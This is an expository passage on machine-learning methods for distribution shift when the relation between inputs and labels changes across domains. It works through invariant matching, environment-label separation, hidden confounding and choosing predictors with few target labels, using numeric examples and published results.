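The conditional invariant penalty does better here because it looks for inputs that follow the label. Suppose a third input, X_3 = Y + noise, has no shift of its own in any domain. The variance of the label noise is 0.2 and that of the input noise is 0.1, so a regression on the source gives X_3 a weight of 2/3. If the average label falls by 2, the average prediction falls by 4/3. The remaining bias is 2/3, which adds 0.44 to the squared error instead of 4. When the sources have the same a_Y, the general formula is

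R_t = σ²/(1 + q) + (a_Y,s − a_Y,t)²/(1 + q)²

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and q is the signal-to-noise ratio of the invariant features. In the example, q is 2, so the penalty for the shift is divided by nine.

Chen and Bühlmann's own method, conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM), has a target error of the same form but can use more of the inputs. It first uses the conditional penalty to build a stand-in for the label, then subtracts from every input the part that this stand-in explains and applies marginal matching to what is left. The guarantee requires at least two sources, some combination of the inputs that keeps the same relation to the label in every source, and a target input shift that is a combination of the shifts among the sources.

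The remaining term can sometimes be removed. In the example with X_3, the mean of X_3 falls by exactly as much as the mean of the label, so a developer could measure the fall and subtract it. Chen and Bühlmann describe ways to remove the term in general, with a small extra error. But if none of the invariant features carries information about the label, no method can resolve the ambiguity seen in the one-input example.

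### Why effects of the label are informative and causes are not

A cause of the label takes its value before the label does, so changing how the label depends on it does not change its distribution. In the coin example, heads are equally common whether label 1 follows heads 90% or 30% of the time. More inputs would not help if they were all causes, since any distribution of causes is compatible with any label mechanism.

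Du and Xiang, in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, show this for linear models. Let the inputs and the label in domain d follow

X = γY + BX + N_X

Y = β_d·X + N_Y

where γ contains the direct effects of the label on the inputs, B the effects of the inputs on one another, and β_d the label mechanism. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

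X = (γβ_dᵀ + B)X + γN_Y + N_X

This describes the inputs without reference to the label, and β_d appears only multiplied by γ. If the label does not affect any of the inputs, γ is zero and β_d drops out, so a change in the mechanism does not change P(X).

Developers in that position can rely only on the sources. In *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Zhang and colleagues assume that X causes Y and that the target's mechanism comes from the same population as the sources' mechanisms. The prediction with the lowest expected KL divergence is then the average of the mechanisms, which developers estimate by averaging P(Y|X) over the sources. For the two hospitals that disagreed in the coin example, this gives the same probabilities as pooled training. Averaging is a reasonable hedge, but it does not use the target's inputs.

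The results change when a feature is an effect of the label, as in another example from Chen and Bühlmann. The label has one cause, with Y = X_1 + a_Y, and one of its effects is X_3 = Y + noise, where the noise has variance 0.1. The shift a_Y varies among the sources, so the label mechanism does shift. In the target a_Y is 0, so the causal predictor X_1 has no error. The conditional penalty selects X_3 and has an error of 0.1, while CIRM has an error of 1 and marginal matching has an error of 4. Chen and Bühlmann accept that the choice of 0 favours the causal predictor. If a_Y were 3, the causal predictor's error would be 9, and that of X_3 would still be 0.1.

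Chen and Bühlmann also offer a partial remedy for such mixed problems. If developers know which inputs are causes of the label, they can regress the label and its effects on those causes and work with the residuals, which form a purely anticausal problem. This method handles a shift in the average label but assumes that the coefficients of the causes stay the same. They left the general case open.

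### The invariant matching property

Du and Xiang take up the case in which those coefficients change. Their earlier example has two causes of the label, X_1 and X_2, and one effect, X_3:

Y = aX_1 + X_2 + N_Y

X_3 = Y + X_1 + N_3

where a differs between domains and the causes and noise terms all have variance 1.

The formula given earlier for the best predictor follows in a few steps.

1. Someone who knows only the causes would predict aX_1 + X_2 for the label and (1 + a)X_1 + X_2 for X_3. Call the second prediction M.
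2. The part of X_3 that the causes don't explain is X_3 − M = N_Y + N_3. The two noise terms have equal variance, so the best guess of N_Y is half of this amount.
3. The best prediction of the label is therefore aX_1 + X_2 + ½(X_3 − M).
4. Since aX_1 + X_2 equals M − X_1, the coefficient a disappears from the formula:

E[Y|X] = ½M − X_1 + ½X_3, where M = E[X_3|X_1, X_2]

Only M changes between domains, and estimating it requires no labels.

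Suppose a is 1 in the source and −3 in the target. The best source predictor from all three inputs is ½X_2 + ½X_3, while the best target predictor is −2X_1 + ½X_2 + ½X_3. They differ by 2X_1, so the source predictor has an excess squared error of 4 in the target. The target regression gives M = −2X_1 + X_2, and substituting this into the formula gives the best target predictor exactly.

| Predictor | Squared error in the source (a = 1) | Squared error in the target (a = −3) |
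|---|---|---|
| Causes only, fitted to the source | 1 | 17 |
| All inputs, fitted to the source | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Matching formula, with M from each domain | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A single source is not enough to learn the formula from data alone. Where a is 1, M is exactly 2X_1 + X_2, so a regression that includes M alongside X_1 and X_2 has no unique solution. It could set the coefficient of M to zero and return the source predictor, which would never adapt. Adding a second source with a = 0 makes the solution unique. In that source, M is X_1 + X_2 and the best predictor is −½X_1 + ½X_2 + ½X_3, so only the coefficients ½, −1 and ½ fit both sources. Du and Xiang prove that two sources always suffice if the regression that defines M differs between them. The method therefore relies on the same disagreement between sources that causes class-conditional matching to discard useful features.

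They call the general relation the invariant matching property. It holds for an input X_k and two sets of inputs, R and S, if the best linear predictor of Y from S equals

λ × (best linear predictor of X_k from R) + η·X

with the same λ and η in every domain. There can be several such relations. In the example, predicting X_2 from X_1 and X_3 also works, but only while the distribution of X_2 stays the same. Predicting X_1 from the other two does not work, because a enters that regression in a more complicated way.

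If the variance of N_Y also changes, the best guess in the second step is no longer one half and the formula fails. The simpler relation E[Y|X_1, X_2] = M − X_1 still holds, but it doesn't use the information in each individual X_3, so its error in the example is 1 instead of 0.5.

Du and Xiang applied the method to COVID-19 case numbers, training it on five cities in the western United States and testing it on eight cities and counties, mostly in the east. They used 12 inputs that change over time, such as temperature and the number of tests. A method that searches for a fixed relation between inputs and label found none, which suggests that the mechanism did vary. In the four places with the fewest cases, the average squared error was 0.117 for the matching method, 0.168 for ordinary regression and 0.107 for the conditional invariant penalty. In the other four, the errors were 0.506, 0.554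 and 0.624, in the same order. Marginal matching was far worse, at about 1.2 in both groups. The matching method's advantage over ordinary regression was not very consistent. It had a lower error than ordinary regression in five of the eight places, and its lead in the first group came entirely from New York County.

### Environment-label separation

With classes instead of numbers, the target is a set of probabilities and a linear formula no longer suffices. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, propose a condition for this case, environment-label separation. It holds for a set of inputs X_S if

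P_d(Y = y|X_S = x) = ρ_y(x, ψ_d(x))

where the function ρ_y is the same in every domain and ψ_d does not involve the label. Developers can learn ρ_y from the labelled sources and estimate ψ_d from the target's unlabelled inputs.

An effect of the label supplies both functions. Suppose that doctors prescribe a drug to 60% of patients with label 1 and 20% of patients with label 0, in every hospital and whatever the coin shows. Let p be the unknown probability of label 1 after heads in the target. The share of heads patients who receive the drug is then

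0.6p + 0.2(1 − p)

In a source with the 0.9 and 0.1 mechanism, this share is 56%. If the target's records show 32%, the solution is p = (0.32 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.3. If 48% of tails patients receive the drug, their probability of label 1 is 0.7. The mechanism is therefore reversed in the target, and using these estimates to predict from X_c lowers the error rate from 70% to 30%. This method applies the confusion-matrix correction for label shift separately at each value of the causal features.

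For L classes, Goddard and Xiang use L − 1 effects of the label, X_1 to X_{L−1}, and write the same calculation with matrices:

ψ_t(x) = V(x) U_t(x), so U_t(x) = V(x)⁻¹ ψ_t(x)

U_t(x) lists the unknown class probabilities. V(x) has one column per class. Its first L − 1 rows contain the average of each effect given the class and X_S = x, and its last row is all ones because the probabilities add up to 1. ψ_t(x) lists the averages of the effects given X_S = x in the target, followed by a 1. In the prescription example, V has rows (0.6, 0.2) and (1, 1).

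They prove that this recovers P_t(Y|X_S) under the following conditions:

- The label is a direct cause of each chosen effect, and the process that produces the effect, including its noise, is the same in every domain.
- X_S contains all the other direct causes of the chosen effects and nothing that the label affects.
- V(x) is invertible at every x, so the effects distinguish all the classes.

The label mechanism can change in any way, and the label can have hidden causes as long as they don't also influence the chosen effects. But, as with the confusion matrix, the inversion magnifies small errors if the classes barely differ in their effects.

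Requiring L − 1 effects is demanding when there are many classes, so Goddard and Xiang also describe a version that uses a single effect. It assumes that the class probabilities follow a logistic model and fits the model's parameters to the target's averages. Another way to get more equations from one effect would be to use its whole distribution instead of its average. That requires the whole distribution to be stable given the label, an assumption close to the one behind the related framework of sparse joint shift.

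The resulting classifier predicts from X_S alone, without the individual patient's value of the effect. This suits a hospital that must predict before anyone writes a prescription but has older records that include prescriptions. If the prescription is already known, the hospital can use Bayes' rule to update the estimate, which in the example would lower the error rate from 30% to 28%.

Goddard and Xiang do not assume that developers know which inputs are stable effects. Their algorithm tries each combination of effects and X_S, estimates V from the pooled sources and ψ_t from the target, and scores the combination. The score is the target error rate implied by the estimated probabilities plus a penalty for effects whose average residual differs between sources. The implied error rate measures the model's confidence and equals the true error rate only if the separation holds. The matrix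 formula also doesn't keep its estimates between 0 and 1, so a bad combination could appear to have a negative error rate. The penalty is the only protection against this, and it compares sources with one another.

In the simulations, the coefficients of the label mechanism lay between 1 and 2 in the sources and between −4 and 0 in the target, while the mechanism for the effects stayed the same. With two classes and one effect, the method averaged about 95% accuracy, and an ordinary neural network about 45%. Stabilised regression, which selects inputs with a fixed relation to the label, scored about 50% because it rarely found any, so its predictions were mostly guesses. The method also beat these alternatives with up to six classes, though its accuracy fell when only one effect was available.

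They also tested it on a light tunnel, a tabletop device in which a coloured lamp shines through two polarising filters onto light sensors. The task was to predict which of three levels the brightness of the lamp's green component fell into. The three domains restricted this brightness to a low, medium or high range, and each served as the target in turn. Ordinary networks and logistic regression averaged at most 50% accuracy on the low and high targets and 25% on the medium one. The neural-network version of the new method was more accurate than every alternative on all three targets.

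Neither test shows how well the method would work in a hospital. The simulated data satisfy the method's main assumption by construction. In the light tunnel, the experimenters changed how often each brightness occurred but didn't change the optics. This is close to label shift, so simpler corrections might also work. None of the competing methods used the unlabelled target inputs, so the comparisons show the value of adapting to the target but not whether this method adapts better than others.

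### Rebuilding the target's class distributions from several sources

The older approach of Zhang and colleagues does not need any single input to be stable. It is for anticausal problems in which both P(Y) and P(X|Y) change, and it assumes that the target's distribution within each class is a mixture of the sources' distributions for that class:

P_t(X|Y=y) = Σ_i α_iy P_i(X|Y=y), with Σ_i α_iy = 1

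Suppose early pneumonia causes a faint shadow and advanced pneumonia a dense one. Among pneumonia patients, 20% have advanced disease in hospital A and 80% in hospital B. In both hospitals, 90% of healthy patients have clear images and 10% have a faint shadow. A target hospital supplies unlabelled images, of which 72% are clear, 18% show a faint shadow and 10% a dense one. Only healthy patients have clear images, so 0.72/0.9 = 80% of the patients are healthy and 20% have pneumonia. Only advanced pneumonia causes dense shadows, so 10% of the patients have advanced disease, which is half of those with pneumonia. The target's pneumonia distribution is therefore an equal mixture of those in A and B.

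This determines the correct predictions. In the target, a patient with a faint shadow has pneumonia with probability 0.10/0.18 = 56%, and a patient with a dense shadow certainly has it. Exact class-conditional matching would have to merge the two kinds of shadow, because their shares among pneumonia patients differ between A and B. It could then only give every patient with a shadow the same probability, 71%.

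With richer inputs, the method finds the weights and class frequencies that minimize the MMD between the mixture and the target's P(X). The weights may be negative as long as the result is a valid distribution, so the target can lie somewhat outside the range of the sources. For example, a target in which 90% of pneumonia patients have advanced disease would get a weight of 7/6 for B and −1/6 for A.

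Zhang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if no combination of the sources' distributions for one class can be written as a combination of those for the other classes. They consider this a mild condition for continuous inputs. It fails, however, in precisely the case where the domains differ only in their label mechanism. If hospitals 1 and 2 have the same P(X), then

P_1(Y=1)P_1(X|Y=1) + P_1(Y=0)P_1(X|Y=0) = P_2(Y=1)P_2(X|Y=1) + P_2(Y=0)P_2(X|Y=0)

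Rearranging the equation with the label-1 terms on one side and the label-0 terms on the other gives a combination of label-1 terms equal to a combination of label-0 terms, which the condition forbids. Having several sources therefore does not remove the need for inputs that respond to the label.

On product reviews, one version of the method averaged 51.7% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for a classifier trained on the pooled sources. The researchers had built these targets by sampling from all the source domains, which guaranteed that the mixture assumption held. The assumption was not guaranteed for four collections of object photographs, on which the same version averaged 55.1% and the pooled classifier averaged 50.5%. Most of that gain came from one collection, and a simpler rule that combined the source classifiers with one weight per source averaged 54.7%.

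### Finding a stable effect and relying on it

In many datasets, the label has no effects. The pneumonia labels that Zech and colleagues used, for example, came from software that read the radiologists' reports afterwards. A radiologist's verdict can influence treatment, but the software's labels influenced nothing in the patients' records. If another hospital used software with a looser rule, the difference could not be detected from its unlabelled records. Unlabelled data are more likely to help when the label is itself an event with consequences, such as a diagnosis that doctors act on.

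Where stable effects exist, developers still have to find them. The matching method searches every combination of X_k, R and S, about 4.2 million for 12 inputs, and Du and Xiang consider this impractical for about 15 inputs or more. With so many candidates, some will seem to fit by chance. Du and Xiang reduce the effect of these chance fits by discarding relations that predict poorly and averaging over the rest. In simulations where both the label mechanism and the inputs changed, they checked the selected relations against three conditions that together guarantee validity. On average, the relations met the individual conditions in 88%, 72% and 70% of cases. Some relations that failed a condition may still have been valid, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

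Causal knowledge can replace part of this search. A developer who knows that X_3 is a stable effect can use a single labelled source to learn how X_3 depends on the label and X_1. The developer can then use additional sources to check that this dependence is stable.

Source data cannot show that the effect remains stable in the target, however many sources there are. In the three-input example, suppose a stays at 1 in the target but the equation for X_3 changes to X_3 = Y + 2X_1 + N_3. The inputs then have the same distribution as if a had risen to 2 and the equation for X_3 had not changed. The matching formula assumes that a rose, so its excess squared error is 1, compared with 0.25 for the unadapted source predictor.

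Classification has the same weakness. If the target hospital still has the 0.9 and 0.1 mechanism but prescribes more cautiously, so that 40% of patients with label 1 receive the drug instead of 60%, then 38% of heads patients receive it. The method therefore estimates the probability of label 1 as 0.45 for heads, and by the same calculation as 0.05 for tails. It predicts label 0 for everyone and is wrong for 50% of patients, compared with 10% for the source rule it replaced.

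Small changes do less harm. Du and Xiang tested this by gradually disturbing the one effect their method relied on. Under mild disturbances, the median error barely changed, but the spread of errors grew quickly, so a few cases had very large errors. Goddard and Xiang give a bound on the target error that includes the difference in V between source and target, which developers cannot measure without target labels. They leave guarantees for effects that are only approximately stable to future work.

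As under label shift, unlabelled data can contradict the assumption if the share of patients with a prescription falls outside the possible range, here 20% to 60% at every x. With two classes, two effects allow a better test because each gives its own estimate of the same probability. If prescriptions imply a probability of 0.45 and follow-up appointments imply 0.9, at least one of the effects has shifted. The two estimates can also agree and both be wrong, for instance if one change in hospital policy reduces both prescriptions and appointments.

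## Changes in the label relation in real data, and the value of target labels

The limits of matching matter more in practice the more often P(Y|X) changes between training and deployment. In tabular data, such as census or hospital records, most large drops in accuracy seem to come from such changes, though the measurements rarely show what caused the changes. Target labels help whatever the cause, and a few dozen are sometimes enough.

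### Splitting a drop in accuracy

A model can lose accuracy in a new domain because the inputs are different or because the same inputs have different labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), separated the two with an existing method called DISDE. Let r_s(x) and r_t(x) be a model's error rates at input x in the source and the target. We can compare them only at inputs that occur in both domains, so DISDE defines a shared distribution of inputs,

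S(x) ∝ P_s(x) P_t(x) / (P_s(x) + P_t(x))

which is high only where both domains have many inputs. The total change in the error rate is then the sum of three steps:

1. E_S[r_s] − E_s[r_s], the effect of moving from source inputs to shared inputs.
2. E_S[r_t] − E_S[r_s], the effect of changing the labels while the inputs stay the same.
3. E_t[r_t] − E_S[r_t], the effect of moving from shared inputs to target inputs.

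The first and third steps are the P(X) part, and the second is the P(Y|X) part.

For example, suppose 80% of source patients are young and 20% are old, and the target has the reverse. The model is wrong for 10% of young and 20% of old patients in the source, and for 20% and 30% in the target. Its overall error rate rises from 12% to 28%. The shared distribution has equal numbers of young and old patients. Moving from the source's age mix to the shared one raises the error rate from 12% to 15%, the change in P(Y|X) raises it to 25%, and moving to the target's age mix raises it to 28%. The change in P(Y|X) therefore accounts for 10 of the 16 points. In real data, developers estimate the shared distribution by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs and using its predictions to reweight the examples.

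Even when the P(Y|X) part is large, a better predictor may not exist. When the coin's probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the source rule's error rate rises from 10% to 40%. The change in P(Y|X) accounts for the whole rise, but the source rule is still the best one. Liu and colleagues therefore also report relative regret, which is the target error of the source-fitted model divided by the lowest target error for the same type of model, minus 1. It is 0% in this example and 133% when the probabilities change to 0.3 and 0.7. Relative regret was small on five comparisons between demographic groups that researchers often use as benchmarks, so these benchmarks provide little evidence about how methods handle a change in P(Y|X).

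### How common the changes are

Liu and colleagues built new tests from shifts across place and time. Three of their five datasets come from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. The tasks are to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has recently moved house, or has public health insurance. The other two cover the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides.

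The table shows the results for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The last column gives the R² of a straight-line fit between source and target accuracy across 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings. An R² of 1 would mean that source accuracy predicts target accuracy perfectly.

| Task | Change of domain | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
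| Taxi ride length | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older people in California | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

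Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially because they found few natural examples in which the change in P(X) dominated. When it does dominate, models that are accurate in the source tend to be accurate in the target. Developers have much less reason to expect the model with the best source accuracy to be the best in the target when the change in P(Y|X) dominates.

In 87.2% of pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, the change in P(Y|X) caused over half of the drop. This figure comes from the main analysis, but the paper's introduction gives 80%. The paper also gives 169 as both the number of pairs with large drops and the total number of pairs, so it is unclear how many pairs the percentage describes. The percentage covers only large drops, so it does not show how often P(Y|X) differs between two arbitrary places.

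A 2025 revision of the same study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), expanded it to 8 datasets, 172 pairs of domains and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model type and settings mattered more than the details of the robust objective.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, keeping only those where well-tuned models lost significant accuracy. The losses ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly. None of the 19 methods consistently beat the ordinary baselines. Some robust methods narrowed the gap between source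 and target accuracy, but had lower source accuracy. The comparison included DANN, CORAL and MMD, which match P(Z), but no method that matches P(Z|Y).

Gardner and colleagues found that source accuracy and the change in class frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Their study was not designed to separate the kinds of shift, and this result is consistent with label shift or with a change in P(Y|X) or P(X), since any of these can change the class frequencies. Methods meant to withstand label shift did not close the gaps between source and target accuracy, but they had no target data from which to estimate the new frequencies.

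Unlike Liu and colleagues, Gardner and colleagues found a strong correlation, 0.81, between source and target accuracy. One likely reason is that they pooled 15 tasks of different difficulty, and an easy task tends to be easy in both domains. By contrast, each R² value in the table comes from comparing models on a single task and a single pair of domains.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, tried to measure every kind of shift in eight of the TableShift datasets. They used mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If D is the domain, concept shift is I(Y; D|X), the information that the domain gives about the label once the input is known. Their estimates for seven of the datasets lie between 1.88 and 2.13. These values are impossible because a yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit of information. The true values must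 satisfy

I(Y; D|X) = I(Y; D) + I(X; D|Y) − I(X; D)

Substituting their estimates of the three terms on the right gives values between 0.02 and 0.42 bits across the eight datasets. These values are consistent with some concept shift in every dataset, but the estimates come from the same software and may also be wrong.

Most of this evidence comes from American data, and the studies share many census tables. Liu and colleagues expect changes in P(Y|X) to be rarer for images and text because the input usually contains most of what determines the label. They make an exception for very noisy labels, and the disagreements over chest X-ray labels suggest that this exception can apply to medical images.

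### A hidden variable with the same effect

A measured change in P(Y|X) can come from an unrecorded variable whose frequency differs between domains, even if the label mechanism is the same. Suppose that in every hospital the label matches the coin (1 for heads, 0 for tails) for patients without a certain gene variant, and is the opposite for patients with it. Nobody records the variant, which occurs in 10% of source patients and 70% of target patients. The probability of label 1 after heads is then 0.9 in the source and 0.3 in the target, and after tails it is 0.1 in the source and 0.7 in the target. These probabilities are the same as in the earlier example, where the mechanism itself reversed.

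In general, if U is the unrecorded variable,

P_d(y|x) = Σ_u P(y|x, u) P_d(u|x)

The first factor can be the same everywhere while the second varies. The label mechanism is then stable if we count U among the causal features. For a model that uses only X, the loss is the same in either case, but the available remedies differ. If the hospitals begin to record the variant, one rule predicts every label correctly in both domains.

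Liu and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a model trained on income data from California, which lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. They traced the change in P(Y|X) largely to educated people in jobs such as management, law and teaching. These jobs depend on communication, and most Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish. The standard dataset does not include English proficiency, so Liu and colleagues retrieved it from the original survey. Adding it reduced the drop to 2.1 points. The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota, where language is an unlikely explanation for the shift.

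English proficiency could help because it varies within California, so the source data showed how it relates to income. Other hidden variables are constant within each domain. Reddy and colleagues give the example of food stamps, for which each American state has its own eligibility rules. As with hospital guidelines, recording the rule would help only if some source states had rules similar to the target's.

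### Hidden confounding

A hidden confounder is an unobserved variable U that affects both the inputs X and the label Y. Reddy and colleagues argue that shifts in hidden confounders explain why ordinary training so often does as well as methods that look for invariant features. A change in P(U) generally changes P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y). Neither covariate shift nor label shift then holds, so there is no sound basis for matching either P(Y|Z) or P(Z|Y). Only P(X, Y|U) stays the same, but developers cannot observe U.

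A small example shows the effect. Let U be a constant u within each domain, and let

X = u + N_X

Y = X − 3u + N_Y

where the noise terms have mean 0 and N_X has variance 1. Within any domain, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But the average of X is u and the average of Y is −2u, so domains with higher X have lower Y. If two equally large sources have u = −1 and u = 1, ordinary regression on the pooled data gives a slope of −0.5, which has the wrong sign. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when groups are combined. In a target with u = 3, the pooled rule predicts −1.5 when X = 3, while the true average is −6.

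The average of X in each domain reveals u. A model that also receives this average can learn the rule Y = X − 3 × (average of X) from the two sources, and this rule predicts correctly in the target. The method needs unlabelled target inputs, and it works only because U affects X in the same way everywhere. Reddy and colleagues ran a similar simulation. Ordinary regression learned the wrong trend. So did the invariance methods IRM and VREx, and Group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst source. Adding summary statistics for each domain to the regression's inputs restored the correct trend, and adding a recorded proxy for U improved the predictions further.

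They also offer a theorem to show that good prediction under hidden confounding requires learning relationships specific to each domain. For the case in which X causes Y, the proof assumes two inequalities:

I(Z; D|Y) ≥ I(Z; D) and I(Y; D) ≥ I(Y; D|Z)

The first term, I(Z; D|Y), is zero exactly when class-conditional matching succeeds. By the chain rule for mutual information, I(Z; D|Y) − I(Z; D) equals I(Y; D|Z) − I(Y; D). The first inequality requires this difference to be at least zero and the second requires it to be at most zero, so both can hold only if it is exactly zero. Hidden confounding does not guarantee that, so the simulation supports the recommendation better than the theorem does.

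On the TableShift data, XGBoost averaged 77.0% accuracy in unseen domains and an ordinary neural network 73.3%. Group DRO averaged 72.3%, IRM 64.9% and VREx 63.1%. These are averages over five randomly chosen configurations, which puts methods that are sensitive to their penalty weight at a disadvantage. VREx reached only 59.7% in the source domains, so it had failed to fit even the training data. The results are a reason not to use these methods without careful tuning, but they are weak evidence about whether invariance is a good goal.

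### Predictors restricted to causal features

If the label mechanism is stable and the data include all the causes of the label, a predictor based on those causes should work in every domain. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this idea on 16 tabular datasets. They sorted the features into four groups: those that clearly cause the label, those that arguably do, those that the label causes, and the rest. According to Reddy and colleagues, models using all the features were more accurate than models using only the causal or arguably causal ones, in both the source domains and new ones.

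Reddy and colleagues used the same grouping in their experiments. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, first in the source and then in unseen domains.

| Method | Clearly causal features | Also arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2 / 69.9 | 84.8 / 76.7 | 85.2 / 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 / 69.7 | 81.9 / 73.8 | 83.6 / 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 / 69.6 | 83.8 / 73.5 | 78.4 / 72.3 |
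| IRM | 67.9 / 61.2 | 68.2 / 63.0 | 71.2 / 64.9 |

The strictly causal models had the lowest accuracy in new domains. With XGBoost, they also lost the most accuracy between source and target, 11.3 points compared with 8.2 for the model using all features. But almost all of XGBoost's improvement came from adding the arguably causal features. The remaining features added only 0.3 points in new domains and slightly reduced the accuracy of the neural network and Group DRO.

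The theory's conditions probably did not hold in these experiments, so the results do not contradict it. The clearly causal group deliberately omits features whose role is uncertain, and some of these are likely to be real causes. An omitted cause acts like any other hidden variable, so P(Y|X) can change for the features that remain. The experiments show that known causes are a poor substitute for all causes, but they cannot show how a predictor with every cause would perform.

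Even with every cause recorded, restricting a model to them pays off only if the shift is large. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* illustrates this with a simplified model of skin cancer:

Y = X_1 + X_2 + N_Y

X_3 = Y + N_3 and X_4 = Y + N_4

The causes X_1 and X_2 represent genetic predisposition and sun exposure, and X_3 and X_4 represent two symptoms. All noise terms have variance 1. In the target, the averages of X_1 and X_2 rise by t, X_3 rises by a further t for reasons unrelated to the disease, and the mechanisms for Y and X_4 stay the same.

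| Predictor fitted to the source | Squared error, t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom X_4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four inputs | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The model with all inputs beats the causal model up to a shift of about 2.4. Using all the features would therefore do better on a benchmark with moderate shifts, but worse than using the causes on one with extreme shifts. The best set of inputs at t = 2 and t = 3 includes an effect of the label, but to choose it a developer has to know which symptom is stable.

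### What a few target labels reveal

Labelled target examples can answer questions that no amount of unlabelled data can. In the coin example, the inputs look the same whether or not the mechanism has reversed. Suppose a developer has 25 labelled target patients and must choose between the source rule, which is wrong 70% of the time in the target, and the opposite rule, which is wrong 30% of the time. Choosing the rule that is right for most of the 25 patients has a 98% chance of picking the better one. Estimating the new probabilities is harder, because only about 12 of the patients got heads, which gives the estimate of 0.3 a standard error of 0.13.

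It also matters which examples developers label. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues trained one model on reweighted source data and another on reweighted target data, then fitted a small decision tree to find where their predictions differed most. Adding 250 labelled people from that region of the data improved accuracy more than adding 250 people chosen at random from Puerto Rico. This comparison doesn't count the labelled target data needed to find the region, and the case study had 4,000 Puerto Rican examples available. Selecting model settings by accuracy on labelled target data also clearly improved tree-based and robust methods, while three ways of selecting them from source data gave similar results to one another.

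### How many labels it takes to choose a predictor

The skin cancer paper works out when a small labelled sample is enough to choose among several source-trained predictors. Its setting is linear regression with squared loss. A developer has K candidate sets of features, perhaps because the causal structure is only partly known, and fits a predictor to plentiful source data for each. The margin Δ is the difference in target risk between the best candidate and another one. If n is the number of target labels, the developer can reliably benefit from the best candidate if every margin is at least about

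log(K) / n

This assumes that the best candidate's excess risk is small, the source data are plentiful, and the target inputs are not too different from the source inputs. The method also needs a minimum number of target labels, which grows slightly faster than the number of features.

The reason for dividing by n and not by √n is that similar predictors are easy to compare. Let f be the best possible predictor in the target and g another one with excess risk Δ. The difference between their squared errors on one example is

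(Y − g)² − (Y − f)² = (f − g)² + 2(Y − f)(f − g)

The average of this difference is Δ. The second term is noise with variance 4σ²Δ, where σ² is the variance of the label around f, so the noise shrinks as the two predictors become more alike. If we ignore the variation in the first term, the standard error over n labels is 2σ√(Δ/n), which is below Δ once n exceeds 4σ²/Δ. The factor log(K) appears because the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that at least one bad candidate looks good by luck.

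The theorem does not specify its constants. The table below gives the requirement with the constant set to 1 and 512 candidates, the number of subsets of nine features, so log(K) is 6.2. The last column shows what the standard guarantee would require if the developer chose the candidate with the lowest error on the target sample.

| Margin | Labels needed by the paper's method | Labels needed by simple selection |
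|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 624 |
| 0.02 | 312 | about 15,600 |

Doubling the number of candidates to 1,024 adds only 7 labels at a margin of 0.1. Halving the margin doubles the number of labels.

To reach this rate, the method works in stages.

1. Split the target data in half and fit a regression to the first half alone.
2. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from that regression. If none remain, use the regression.
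3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours those with low error.
4. Discard candidates that are too far from the average, and repeat the third step with the rest.
5. Stop when no more candidates drop out and use the average. If all of them drop out in one round, use the candidate from that round that was closest to the average.

The second step ensures that the result is never much worse than ignoring the source, an approach whose excess risk is roughly d/n for d features. This step also reduces K, since only candidates that pass it count towards log(K) in the final rate.

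A lower bound shows that the dependence on the margin is unavoidable. With two candidates and unlimited source data, if n is below a constant times 1/Δ, then for every algorithm there is some pair of domains on which its excess risk is at least Δ/8 with a fixed positive probability. The upper and lower bounds therefore match for two candidates. It is not known whether the factor log(K) is necessary for larger collections.

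In the skin cancer example, the margin between the model with all inputs and the one with the causes and X_4 is 0.83 at t = 3 and only 0.06 at t = 1. Large shifts are therefore easy to handle with a few labels. Small shifts need more labels, but choosing the wrong model then does little harm. In simulations with four labels, the method had trouble at intermediate shifts, especially when it had more candidates to choose from. With eight labels, it came much closer to the best stable predictor.

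The theorem about choosing candidates does not require a stable label mechanism, but the suggested ways of finding good candidates do. If the mechanism has changed so much that every source-trained predictor is poor, the second step should reject them all. The developer is then left with ordinary regression on the target labels, which needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε to reach an excess risk of ε.

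### Tests on physical and biological data

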